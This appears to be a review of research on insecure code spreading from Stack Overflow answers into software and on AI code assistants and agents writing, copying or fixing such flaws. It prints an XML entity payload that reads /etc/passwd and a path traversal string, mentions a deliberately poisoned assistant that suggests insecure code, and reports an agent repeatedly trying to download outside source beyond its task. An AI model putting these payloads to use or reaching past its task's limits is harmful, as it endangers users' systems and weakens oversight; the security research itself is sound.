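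The method had changed as well. Zhang and colleagues had used Guesslang to discard anything that wasn't C or C++, but their version is no longer available, so Jallow and Bugiel relied on Cppcheck to reject whatever it could not read as valid code. They also tried 15 versions of Cppcheck to work out which one the original team had used, and version 1.86 came closest. For their main results, however, they chose the newer version 2.13, reasoning that anyone doing the study later would have used it. The newer version reports a different mix of weaknesses, so it may count faults that no editor was trying to fix and miss some that editors did fix.

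The change in scanner version also explains most of the reported growth in weak code. Jallow and Bugiel report that the number of weak snippets rose by 157.5%, from 11,748 to 30,254. When they ran the same version of Cppcheck on both datasets, the increase was 24% with the old version and 22% with the new one. Over the same period, the number of snippets of at least five lines in C and C++ answers grew by 29.5%. Weak snippets therefore did not become proportionally more common, although Jallow and Bugiel conclude that they did.

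Something similar happened with Dicos, the program by Hong and colleagues. It flagged 12,458 answers in the original study and 30,343 in the newer data. But when Jallow and Bugiel ran it on the data release from the original study, it flagged 26,550.

They give no such comparison for the share of weak snippets that nobody had edited. The rise from 69% to 80.6% may be partly real, because recent snippets have had less time to attract an edit, and partly due to the new tools. Still, most of the weak snippets found with either set of tools had never been edited.

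Some fixes arrive years after an answer is posted. One answer posted in January 2013 had three weaknesses and no edits when Zhang and colleagues examined it nearly six years later. In July 2020, someone fixed two of the weaknesses, both of which involved files that the program opened but never closed.

### Warnings without a recorded fix

Jallow and Bugiel also classified about 49 million comments from across the site, mainly by searching for keywords, and judged 8% of them relevant to security. Those comments were on 3.1 million posts. Only 98,139 of the posts, about 3%, also had an edit whose description suggested a security fix. The rate of repair could be much higher, because editors left no description for more than two thirds of all code edits, and many comments that contain a security keyword don't report a flaw.

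Researchers who find flaws don't always report them on the forum. Jallow and Bugiel chose not to comment on the posts their tools had flagged. A scanner's finding doesn't explain the flaw to readers or give them a fix, and some answers contain vulnerable code on purpose because the question was about a vulnerability. They also judged that so many automatic comments would create noise and break the site's code of conduct.

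### Java and Python answers

Java answers about encryption and certificates barely changed. Jallow and Bugiel could trace 2,370 of the snippets that Fischer and colleagues had labelled using data from March 2016. Of these, 687 were insecure. By September 2023, edits had made nine of them secure, just over 1% in seven and a half years. In one of the nine, an editor replaced a weak key size with a stronger one. People had edited snippets in 331 of the posts, but in 256 the edits were cosmetic, such as new names or formatting. In a larger set that Fischer and colleagues labelled in 2018, 10,097 of 16,343 snippets were insecure. Only eight snippets in that set changed label over the next five years.

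Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few readers know enough about encryption libraries to correct this kind of code. Their count leaves out flaws that disappeared in other ways. The 2016 labels did not include the post each snippet came from, so the researchers searched for the code itself and could not find 41% of the snippets. Some of those may have been in posts that users later deleted. Users had also posted another 24,767 Java and Android answers with encryption-related tags since 2016. Nobody has classified those, so the share of insecure answers could be higher or lower today than in 2016.

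Python answers seem to have improved, but it is hard to tell why. Rahman and colleagues searched for commands that programmers often use insecurely, in answers to questions that Python projects on GitHub had cited. In their 2018 data, 18.1% of the questions had at least one insecure answer, compared with 4.9% in their 2022 data.

The sample had changed in odd ways, however. The number of answers rose from 44,966 to 72,202, but the number of snippets in them fell from 529,054 to 239,575. The most common problem was code injection, which can let an attacker run their own commands. The number of snippets with this problem more than doubled, from 2,319 to 5,734. This increase is hard to reconcile with such a large fall in the number of affected questions. Jallow and Bugiel also did not check whether anyone had fixed the insecure answers from 2018, so the fall isn't good evidence that users repaired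 old code.

### An XML answer and its copy

The Java answer whose XML flaw ended up in Apache Lucene-Solr shows how long both lifetimes can be. The answer explains how to print an XML document neatly. Such a document can define abbreviations, called entities, and tell the program to fetch an entity's content from a file:

```xml
<!DOCTYPE note [<!ENTITY secret SYSTEM "file:///etc/passwd">]>
<note>&secret;</note>
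```

A program that processes this document without restrictions replaces `&secret;` with the computer's list of user accounts. An attacker who can submit the document and see the result can therefore read that list.

An edit in March 2021 added the protection that OWASP recommends. By then the answer was more than eleven years old, and the copy in Lucene-Solr was more than nine. Jallow and colleagues still found the old version in Lucene-Solr and in a second project, Apache Chemistry. They report no attempt to exploit it in either.

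They describe three other answers in similar detail:

| Flaw in the answer | Posted | First warning | Corrected | Projects with the old code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XML can make the program read private files | August 2009 | About the start of 2021 | March 2021 | 2 |
| A text function mishandles some characters | September 2008 | September 2016 | October 2016 | 4 |
| A file stays open after an error | February 2012 | April 2013 | June 2017 | Up to 6 |
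| Buffer overflow | May 2010 | October 2011 | February 2012 | 1 |

The delays occurred at different points. Nobody commented on the text function for eight years, but it was fixed 20 days after the first comment. Someone reported the open file after 14 months, and two more people raised the same problem, but the author took more than four years to correct it. The buffer overflow reached STATSD-C, an open-source project, nine days after a commenter described it on the forum.

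### Copies that nobody updated

Jallow and colleagues found these cases while looking for outdated copies, meaning copied snippets that have since changed on the forum but not in the software. They started with 1.5 million Python, Java, JavaScript and C snippets that had at least ten lines and had been edited at least once, which gave 3.5 million versions. They used clone detection to compare every version with the current code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They then used dates and the other rules for choosing a likely source to narrow the matches to 4,755 snippet versions in 2,824 projects.

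Of those versions, 2,405 (51%) were outdated. They appeared in 2,109 projects, almost one in five of the projects in the study. The researchers also compared the histories of the project files and the snippets, and found no project that had replaced its copy with a newer version from the forum.

The 51% applies only to code copied from snippets that someone had edited. The researchers had left out all other snippets, whose copies could not have become outdated. Most of the updates had nothing to do with security. A keyword search picked out 505 posts that might contain a security fix, and two researchers read them. They found 26 posts with a fix for a vulnerability or an ordinary bug that at least one project had missed. In total, 43 projects had missed such a fix. Another 20 posts contained improvements, such as the use of newer language features.

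The search began with the projects' current files, so it could not find copies that someone had already deleted or completely rewritten. Its results therefore don't show how often programmers repair copied code on their own. Verdi and colleagues found such repairs in some of the C++ files they examined. A comment in one file describes the code as an improved and adapted version of the linked answer, so that programmer may have fixed the flaw while copying.

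Thirteen of the 43 projects with missing fixes credited the Stack Overflow post, so a link to the source wasn't enough to keep a copy up to date. Most maintainers seem not to have known about the problem, since they supplied a fix once the researchers contacted them.

Other programmers may have copied the projects while they were still flawed. The 43 projects averaged 1,085 forks each, and one had 16,121. These numbers don't show how many systems are vulnerable, because people abandon many forks and fork owners can bring in later fixes from the original project. But fixing the original may still leave flawed copies.

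Sometimes the forum copy is the outdated one. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues searched 130,719 GitHub projects for 100 Stack Overflow snippets that came from open-source projects but no longer matched them. They found 47 identical copies, 12 of which contained a bug. Only two of the 47 credited Stack Overflow, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the others came from there. Some programmers may have copied the code from the original project before its developers changed it.

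### How many copies exist before a correction

Jallow and colleagues could determine the order of events in 29 cases where a project had copied a flawed snippet and a commenter had pointed out the flaw.

| Interval | Cases | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed version posted to first warning | 29 | 1,394 days | 1,394 days |
| Warning to correction on the forum | 29 | 296 days | 20 days |
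| Copy to warning, when the copy came first | 17 | 1,060 days | 815 days |
| Warning to copy, when the warning came first | 12 | 495 days | 224 days |

For a project that copied the code before the warning, the average wait for a corrected answer was therefore roughly:

1,060 + 296 = 1,356 days, or about 3.7 years

This is an estimate, because the 1,060 days come from 17 of the cases and the 296 days from all 29. It also measures only the time until a correction appeared on the forum. The project's copy remains flawed until someone changes it.

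Suppose that programmers copy a popular flawed snippet 100 times a month. The real rate is unknown and would vary from answer to answer, but a round number makes the effect of the delay easier to see. In 3.7 years they would make about 4,500 copies. Copying can begin as soon as the flawed version is on the page, however, so the full period before the correction is longer:

1,394 + 296 = 1,690 days, or about 4.6 years

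At the same rate, about 5,550 copies would exist by the time someone corrected the answer. The correction reaches none of them by itself.

Most of this delay comes before anyone reports the flaw. If users had corrected every answer on the day of its first warning, programmers would still have made about 4,600 copies. The typical fix came soon after the warning, but a few very slow ones pulled the average up to 296 days. In 12 of the 29 cases, the warning was already on the page when the programmer added the flawed code, so a faster correction might have given that programmer safe code to copy. In the other 17, the comments did not yet mention the flaw.

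These averages come from only 14 posts, and an answer copied by several projects counts more than once. They also leave out the worst outcomes, because all 14 posts eventually received both a warning and a fix. If nobody notices that an answer is insecure, it remains a source of new copies for as long as people use it.

### Why software libraries are easier to update

Tools can automatically warn a project about a flawed library because libraries have version numbers, and public databases list many versions with known vulnerabilities. Some tools, such as Dependabot, can also propose updates. A pasted snippet has no version number, and no comparable public system exists for reporting that it is vulnerable.

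Even with these advantages, many projects use old versions of libraries. Jallow and colleagues cite earlier research in which Android developers were slow to install new versions, leaving known vulnerabilities in their apps. In interviews for another study, developers said they had not updated because they feared incompatibility, saw no need or did not know an update existed. Developers who have pasted a snippet may leave it unchanged for the same reasons.

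## Experiments with developers using forums and AI assistants

Matching forum code to deployed code doesn't show whether developers would have made the same mistakes without a forum, and developers who rely on forums may differ from those who don't. In an experiment, researchers assign each developer a source of help, so if one group writes less secure code, the source is a likely cause.

### Four sources of help for the same Android tasks

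Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment they first published in *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016). They recruited 54 people with some Android experience, most of them students, and divided them into four groups of 13 or 14. The first group could use only the official Android documentation, the second only Stack Overflow, and the third only two books about Android. The fourth could use the books and any website.

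Everyone got the same partly written app and had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks:

- Switch the app to an encrypted connection, although the server's certificate named the wrong address and caused an error.
- Let other apps from the same developer, but nobody else's, use one of the app's services.
- Store the user's login name and password on the phone.
- Make a button dial a customer support number, which an app can do with or without requesting an extra permission.

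The researchers had checked that each source contained a secure solution to every task. Their instructions to the developers did not ask for security. They first scored whether the code worked, then whether the working code was secure.

| Source of help | Tasks solved with working code | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 40% | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Books | 66% | 27 of 37 (73%) |
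| Any source | Just over half | 19 of 29 (66%) |
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 18 of 35 (51%) |

Stack Overflow users solved significantly more tasks than users of the official documentation, but a significantly smaller share of their working solutions was secure. Each group produced 18 secure working solutions, and the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure ones, compared with three from the documentation group. Stack Overflow may therefore have mainly helped people write working but usually insecure code for tasks they would otherwise have failed.

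Whether that is worse depends on what happens to an unfinished task. A developer at work doesn't stop after half an hour, and nearly everyone in the documentation group said they would have done better with other sources. The group using books produced the most secure working solutions, which suggests that developers don't have to choose between working code and secure code. However, only one of the participants who were free to choose their sources opened a book.

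Everyone in the free-choice group read some official documentation, and most visited it more than Stack Overflow. But as time ran out, they often pasted in a snippet from the forum.

The participants opened 139 Stack Overflow threads, of which 41 were relevant to the tasks. Twenty of the 41 had a ready-to-use snippet. Of those 20, ten had only insecure snippets, seven had only secure ones, and three had both. A secure snippet was available in about a quarter of the relevant threads. Only three of the ten threads with nothing but insecure snippets explained the danger.

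### Why developers use insecure code

Some participants knew they were using bad code. One used a snippet after saying "I know this is a very bad idea", and another did the same after remarking that nobody should do this in a real app.

*A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums* (Bai, Akgul and Mazurek, 2019) examines why insecure code ends up in real projects. The researchers looked for Stack Overflow answers that misused encryption and for GitHub projects with matching code. They surveyed 133 of the projects' developers and interviewed 15. The study had no comparison group, so it can suggest motives but can't measure the effect of using a forum.

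In the survey, 104 developers gave a usable answer about how they judge forum code. About half said they looked for good coding practice, read the code closely or wrote tests for it. Twenty only ran the code and kept it if it worked. Another 17 said they rarely or never copied code directly, although the researchers had contacted them because their projects contained code matching a forum snippet. Some may have been embarrassed to admit copying, and others may have got the code elsewhere.

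Twelve of the 15 interviewees had used forums for the project in question, and eight of those had not considered security when deciding whether to use the code. "Just take, use, and go on," one said. Four interviewees blamed their own lack of security knowledge. Others thought the flaw was harmless. One had used the encryption code only to create subscriber ID numbers that would reveal shared subscriptions to a program for cheating in a game.

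Nobody had told any of the 15 developers about the flaw before. After the researchers explained it, 11 said they knew how to fix it, but only two fixed it. One deleted the project, one closed their GitHub account, and the rest changed nothing, so lack of knowledge explains only part of the problem.

### Two early experiments with AI assistants

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 people given access to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, with 14 who worked without it. Most participants were students, and both groups could search the web. The table shows the share of answers that the researchers judged fully secure.

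| Task | With Codex | Without Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The folder task can lead to the same path traversal flaw found in the Node.js file servers. Codex often wrote code that checked whether the path began with `/safedir` without first resolving any `..` in it. An attacker could get past this check with `/safedir/../etc/passwd`.

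The evidence is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". The groups were small, so the 3% and 21% for signing a message were one person out of 33 and three out of 14. When the researchers combined the five tasks and adjusted for experience and training, the difference had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

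People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did on every task. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to have the least secure code. On the folder task, participants with an insecure answer rated their trust in the assistant 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with a secure answer.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They asked students to write a shopping list program in C and gave a randomly chosen group suggestions from a less powerful Codex model. In the 58 programs they analysed, students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without it. The researchers conclude that the assistant introduced no new security risks, which slightly overstates the result, because a 10% increase would still be an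 increase. Of the bugs in the assisted group's code, 63% were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

The two results are less contradictory than the conclusions, because the experiments tested different things:

- **Type of flaw.** Perry and colleagues found the largest differences in encryption, file paths and databases, where insecure code works perfectly with ordinary input. In C, the main danger is mishandled memory, which can also crash a program, so students may have found some of those bugs while testing.
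- **Time.** Sandoval's students had two weeks and a set of ready-made tests. Perry's participants had at most two hours for all the tasks.
- **Measure.** Perry and colleagues graded whole answers, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs.

The choice of language also matters, but it is hard to say how much. Perry's one task in C provides little evidence about the security of Codex's C code, because Codex kept offering JavaScript or Go for that task and nobody copied its output directly. The task showed no clear harm from the assistant either, but this is at most weak support for Sandoval's result. Participants in both experiments were mostly students, so their backgrounds probably don't explain the disagreement.

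In a third experiment from this period, Asare and colleagues had 25 students and professionals write C code with and without GitHub Copilot. According to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), Copilot users wrote more secure code for the harder problem, but Copilot made no difference for the easier one.

Oh and colleagues tested a worse case in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023). They gave professional developers a "poisoned" assistant, one that had been tampered with to suggest insecure code. According to Jost and colleagues, the 30 developers in the laboratory were more likely to write insecure code if they used the poisoned tool. This is good evidence that bad suggestions get past professionals, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant makes them.

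### Newer assistants and working developers

Jost and colleagues tested a newer assistant, Google's Gemini, on a larger group. They hired 159 freelancers to write part of a small website in Python, with user accounts and a list of links for each user. A third had to work without AI, a third used the free version of Gemini, and a third used the paid version. All could consult forums and documentation. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and checked the 138 working programs for five flaws.

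| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's text can run as code on the page) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another website can send requests in the user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

On average, the programs avoided 1.8 of the five flaws without AI, 2.1 with the free version of Gemini and 2.3 with the paid one. These differences fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect modest effects. The results are therefore compatible with a small benefit from Gemini and show no sign of the harm that Perry and colleagues reported.

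Most of the apparent benefit was in password storage and SQL injection. In their comments, 19 participants mentioned protecting the site against SQL injection, but only four mentioned request forgery and two cross-site scripting. The assistant may have helped most with dangers that developers already had in mind. The researchers didn't see the conversations with Gemini, so they couldn't check this.

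Mousavi, Islam and colleagues examined developers' conversations with an AI assistant in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026). They asked 44 professional developers to do two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot (running OpenAI's GPT-4o) and one without AI. The easier task was to open a TLS connection. The harder one used OAuth, a system that lets an app read someone's Gmail data without learning their password.

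Developers were much more likely to complete the harder task with Copilot. Twenty of 22 produced working code with it, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with only ten of 22 without it, in an average of 62 minutes. Stack Overflow had a similar advantage over the official documentation in the Android experiment.

None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. The standard was strict, since a program failed if it had even one fault on the researchers' list, such as not specifying a TLS version. This overall measure couldn't have shown any harm from Copilot, because every program written without it also failed. The counts of individual faults were nearly the same in both groups.

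Only three of the 44 TLS programs accepted every certificate. The researchers had installed the test server's certificate on every machine beforehand, so Java's default check succeeded and participants had no certificate error to work around. In the Android experiment, the certificate did cause an error, and participants found forum snippets that turned off the check.

Perry's finding about overconfidence received little support. Developers recognised that their code was insecure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments, but Copilot made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that programmers overestimate the security of their code even without an AI assistant.

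Newer models have replaced both assistants. Neither experiment tested what happens when a developer hands the whole task to an AI agent. An agent can change many files before anyone reads the result, whereas a developer who pastes in a suggestion has at least seen it. None of these experiments assigned one group to a forum and another to an AI assistant, so they can't show which source leads to more secure code.

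### Developers check that code works but seldom ask if it is secure

Participants using forums and those using AI assistants mostly tested whether their code worked. In Perry's experiment, one participant received message-signing code with a line missing. The participant worked out from the error messages what to add, wrote tests, and submitted the code when it passed, although it was still insecure.

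Participants rarely mentioned security in their searches or prompts. In the Android experiment, only four used the word "secure" or "security" in a search. In Perry's experiment, 1% of the prompts mentioned security or safety, although the instructions had described the problems as security-related.

An explicit request makes a big difference to what people attempt. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues studied 20 computer science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) and later extended the experiment to 40. Naiakshina's thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!*, describes the task as finishing the registration code for a social network. A secure program combines each password with a random value, called a salt, runs the result through a slow calculation that is hard to reverse, and stores the output instead of the password.

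In the experiment described in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, researchers told 20 students to store passwords securely and told another 20 that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use. Fourteen students in the first group attempted a secure solution, compared with two in the second. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) recall in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* that nobody in the second group succeeded.

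Jost and colleagues found that students who copied and pasted code did better on security in the extended experiment. This seems to conflict with the Android results, but the tasks had different defaults. A program stores passwords insecurely unless the programmer adds some code, which a copied snippet can supply, while a certificate check is already there and a copied snippet can remove it. Copying can therefore help or harm security, depending on whether the secure option is the default and on which snippets are easy to find.

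Asking an AI assistant for security also helps, but not reliably. Mousavi and colleagues told all 44 developers that they would evaluate security, yet only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One asked for a security review, received sensible advice and finished the task without following it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the first code it gave accepted every certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. Copilot corrected the code only after the developer asked it to double-check.

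The researchers then added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified TLS versions, but only 42% of the programs that failed to check the server's name. For OAuth, it advised developers to protect secrets and tokens but never mentioned three other faults that all the programs shared. A general request for security can only help with problems the assistant can detect. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional engineers, concludes that assistants leave out security measures unless someone explicitly asks for them.

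### What laboratory tasks leave out

Experiments probably overstate how much insecure code would reach users, because they usually end before a colleague could review the code or a scanner could search it for known faults, as may happen in a company. The size of the overstatement is unclear, because scanners miss some of these flaws and many projects have no reviewer. Mousavi and colleagues found that the scanner CryptoGuard failed to detect the TLS faults they were looking for, and they knew of no automatic tool for the OAuth faults. In the survey by Bai and colleagues, 80 of the 133 developers had worked on their project alone.

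The participants also had little to lose, since insecure code would harm no customers and abandoning a task would not get them into trouble at work. In the Android experiment, 20 people mentioned security while working on the encrypted connection, but nine of them later gave up because the task seemed too difficult or time-consuming for a study. Some of the nine might have persisted in a real job.

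Other features of the experiments could make developers look more careful than usual. Jost et al. and Mousavi et al. told participants that security mattered, which a manager with a deadline may not do. Participants also knew that researchers would examine their code.

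## Whether AI models repeat the flaws found on forums

There is plenty of evidence that AI models write insecure code and some evidence that their flaws match those on forums, but very little evidence about whether they learned those flaws from forums. The cause matters for choosing a remedy. If forum posts are responsible, correcting them or leaving them out of training text should make models safer. Otherwise, correcting the posts would help forum readers but change little in the models.

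### How a forum flaw could reach a model's answer

A language model learns from a large collection of text, which usually includes public code and forum posts. It learns to continue text in ways that were common in that collection, so old advice can outweigh newer, better advice. Firouzi and Ghafari found 2,797 Stack Overflow posts that used AES encryption in Java, of which 39% used ECB mode and 48% used CBC. A model that picked modes in the same proportions would avoid both only about 13% of the time, even though the safer GCM mode has become more common in recent posts. Real models don't follow such proportions exactly, partly because companies train them further on preferred answers and on tasks checked by tests.

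When programmers copy a flawed snippet into public projects, the comment warning about it stays on the forum. Each copy is another example without the warning that a model may learn from. Model developers often remove duplicates from their training text, but they can miss edited copies. A later correction on the forum doesn't change a model that has already finished training.

Whether a model repeats a flaw also depends on the request. Most people ask only for code that works, and "how do I get rid of this certificate error?" looks just like the forum questions whose usual answer was to turn off certificate validation.

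A model can also pick up a flaw while answering, even if it never saw that flaw in training. A chatbot with web search may open an old forum page, an agent may read a vulnerable file in the project it is editing, or a user may paste insecure code into the question. Looking up a page has one advantage over relying on memory, because the search can return the corrected version of a post and the comments below it, if the search tool passes them on.

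### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow on the same questions

The direct comparisons used GPT-3.5, so they are now out of date. In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) gave ChatGPT questions that people had already answered on Stack Overflow. They started from the security-related Java answers that Chen and colleagues had collected and kept only code that compiled, which reduced 3,739 forum snippets to 216. Requiring ChatGPT's code to compile as well left 108 pairs of snippets, from 87 questions. They scanned both sets with CodeQL, a static analysis tool.

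| What CodeQL found | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with at least one flaw | 87 of 108 | 83 of 108 |
| All flaws | 248 | 302 |
| Flaws, counting repeats within a snippet once | 158 | 183 |
| Weak encryption or hashing methods | 95 | 122 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 36 | 20 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 13 | 12 |

In the paper's main result, ChatGPT's code had about a fifth fewer flaws than the forum code, a statistically significant difference. But that test treats every flaw as independent evidence, and a single forum snippet had 24 of them. In the paper's pair-by-pair comparison of snippets, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.25). Slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets than the forum's had at least one flaw. The scan also covered general code quality, so some of the "vulnerabilities" were harmless, such as lines that could never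 run. These results suggest that neither source was clearly safer.

The overlap is better evidence of whether ChatGPT was repeating the forum. Counting repeats once, there were 274 different flaws, and a quarter of them appeared in both snippets of a pair. The totals imply that this was 67 flaws, or about 42% of ChatGPT's. So more than half of ChatGPT's flaws were missing from the paired forum answer, though they may well have appeared in other answers.

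Firouzi and Ghafari asked the same model 100 questions about Java encryption. Each question came from a post that had an accepted answer and broke at least one security rule. Two reviewers, rather than a scanner, checked the replies against a list of 13 rules.

| What the researchers asked for | Replies with no broken rule |
|---|---|
| An answer with a code example | 3 of 100 |
| A "secure" code example | 42 of 100 |
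| A security check of the exact line at fault | 68 of 100 |

The last figure includes the 42 replies that were already clean. Of the 32 that still broke a rule, 30 used CBC mode, which is safe in some settings, so nearly all the final replies would have passed a more lenient standard. But correcting the code required someone who already knew which line was wrong. Asking ChatGPT to check that each line of its code was secure did not help.

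The first result, three clean replies in 100, is weaker evidence than it looks that ChatGPT had learned insecure practices from the forum, because the flawed code was usually in the question itself and ChatGPT carried almost every violation into its reply. *LLM Security Guard for Code* (2024) describes one such post, which used ECB mode, a fixed key and a hard-coded password. When asked for a "secure Java code example", ChatGPT returned code with the same problems. When Firouzi and Ghafari tried the post with a long list of security requirements, ChatGPT switched to GCM but kept the hard-coded password and a fixed salt ("deliciously salty") instead of a random one. ChatGPT was editing the code it had been given, so these replies don't show what it would have written from scratch.

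An earlier test did ask for new programs, with mixed results. According to *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?* (2023), ChatGPT chose ECB mode for a C++ program although it could use any encryption library. The researchers had also expected it to accept the insecure default of two other libraries, as most published examples do, but it evidently did not.

### How secure current models' code is

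The best recent tests run attacks against the generated programs. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the best agent wrote code that was both working and secure on only a quarter of the tasks, although five of the six agents wrote working code about 90% of the time. Most of their failures were therefore working but insecure programs that a user would have accepted. The researchers then repeated the test on four models with one extra sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

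| Model | Working and secure, no mention of security | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

A one-sentence security reminder nearly doubled the scores of three models and barely reduced the share of programs that worked. Those models could evidently write safer code than they did by default. Most tasks still ended without working, secure code. The agents did best on memory errors, which can often be fixed with a local check, such as testing a length before copying data. With or without the reminder, they almost never prevented a program from revealing private information, because doing so depends on a policy the task did not state.

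Models score much higher on smaller tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven companies on 119 short programming tasks, using prompts that did not ask for secure code. Each model attempted every task 100 times. With GPT-4o, 30% of the attempts produced code that worked but was vulnerable to the test attack, compared with 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two years later. Every company's newest flagship produced more secure code than its first flagship in the study, but none eliminated the problem, and some upgrades made it worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble.

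In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) used the same tasks on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The three closed models produced code that both worked and was secure in 73% to 75% of attempts, compared with 57% to 69% for the leading open-weight models. On BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the complete server side of a web application that is then tested with attacks, the closed models scored 56% to 59%. Across 13 models, those better at programming in general also wrote more secure code.

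The gap between 25% and 75% comes mostly from the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues built theirs from real vulnerabilities and favoured difficult ones, while each of the short tasks needs only a single function. All these benchmarks focus on code where security mistakes are easy to make, so their percentages aren't estimates of how much AI-written code is insecure overall.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 features of open-source Python projects that human programmers had first implemented insecurely, removed the code, and asked agents to write it again. The agent that completed the most tasks, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of them but secure code for only 11.8%, leaving about 45% working but vulnerable. When Kadam ran the benchmark on frontier models in 2026, that last figure was 38% to 44%. Models may have improved more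 than this drop suggests, because the figure stays level when the percentages of working and secure code rise by the same number of points. The results don't show that agents are worse than people, since the benchmark includes only features that people had got wrong at first.

How much a request for security helps depends on how researchers measure it. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) covered 400 AI-generated web applications and found that a paragraph of security requirements cut reported problems by about a third. However, fewer reported problems do not necessarily mean more programs that are both usable and secure. Kadam compared 29 techniques for improving security with generating several programs and keeping the best. Twenty-three of the techniques produced fewer scanner warnings, but only six produced working and secure code more often.

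*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a similar split on BaxBench. When the model received detailed security requirements, 86% of its working programs withstood every attack, compared with 65% when the prompt did not mention security. But the number of programs that were both working and secure barely changed, at 18 of 28 with the requirements and 17 without them. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, telling agents which type of weakness to avoid made their code more secure, but the share that worked fell by about seven percentage points.

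### What happens when a model reads flawed code

The closest evidence on what happens when an AI model looks up a flawed page comes from an experiment on flawed code inside a project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 20 places in real C and C++ projects that had once contained a memory error, removed the code, and asked agents to write it again. The task came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the original error.

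All five models wrote secure solutions less often when similar code in the project was insecure. The rate fell by 35 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 91% to 42%. When asked in general terms to write secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% beside secure code and 68% beside insecure code, so the request helped but did not stop the copying. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the test, showed the same pattern. Telling agents to follow the project's style strengthened the effect, while warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code weakened it.

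The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, where agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones and had no need to use the existing code. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of working and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Flaws that could not apply to the new program made no consistent difference. Agents therefore seem to copy relevant patterns rather than become generally careless.

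An agent may trust a stranger's forum answer less than the code in the project it is working on, which it has good reason to match. It may be especially wary if the page includes a warning. However, it may also open the page because it needs code to copy. The experiment can't show which tendency would be stronger, but it does show that an agent may look for outside code without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download the project's original source in half of its attempts. It never succeeded because the researchers had disabled network access.

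The code supplied with a task can have the same influence. In some of the Python tasks used by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the starting file imported an unsafe function for reading YAML, a common data format. Most of the programs the researchers inspected used that function, and all of those were insecure. About one in five called a safe function instead and withstood the attack. The JavaScript version of the task supplied a library that is safe by default, and none of the working programs had the flaw. Making a library safe by default may therefore protect both people and models, even if nobody corrects the old examples.

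### Models can also find and repair flaws

Models can often recognise flaws in code they have written. Sun and colleagues asked the agents that had written the vulnerable programs whether the code contained any bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the specific flaw in 64% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 76%. This suggests that a separate review step is worthwhile, but the researchers asked only about vulnerable programs, so the figures don't show how often a review would raise a false alarm. Without being asked, Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in its closing message in 12% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

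Older models could also do this to some extent. *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* (2024) found that ChatGPT, given carefully written prompts, detected more misuse of encryption in a set of test programs than the scanner CryptoGuard did. GPT-4 wrote working patches for most of the vulnerable file servers that Akhoundali and colleagues found.

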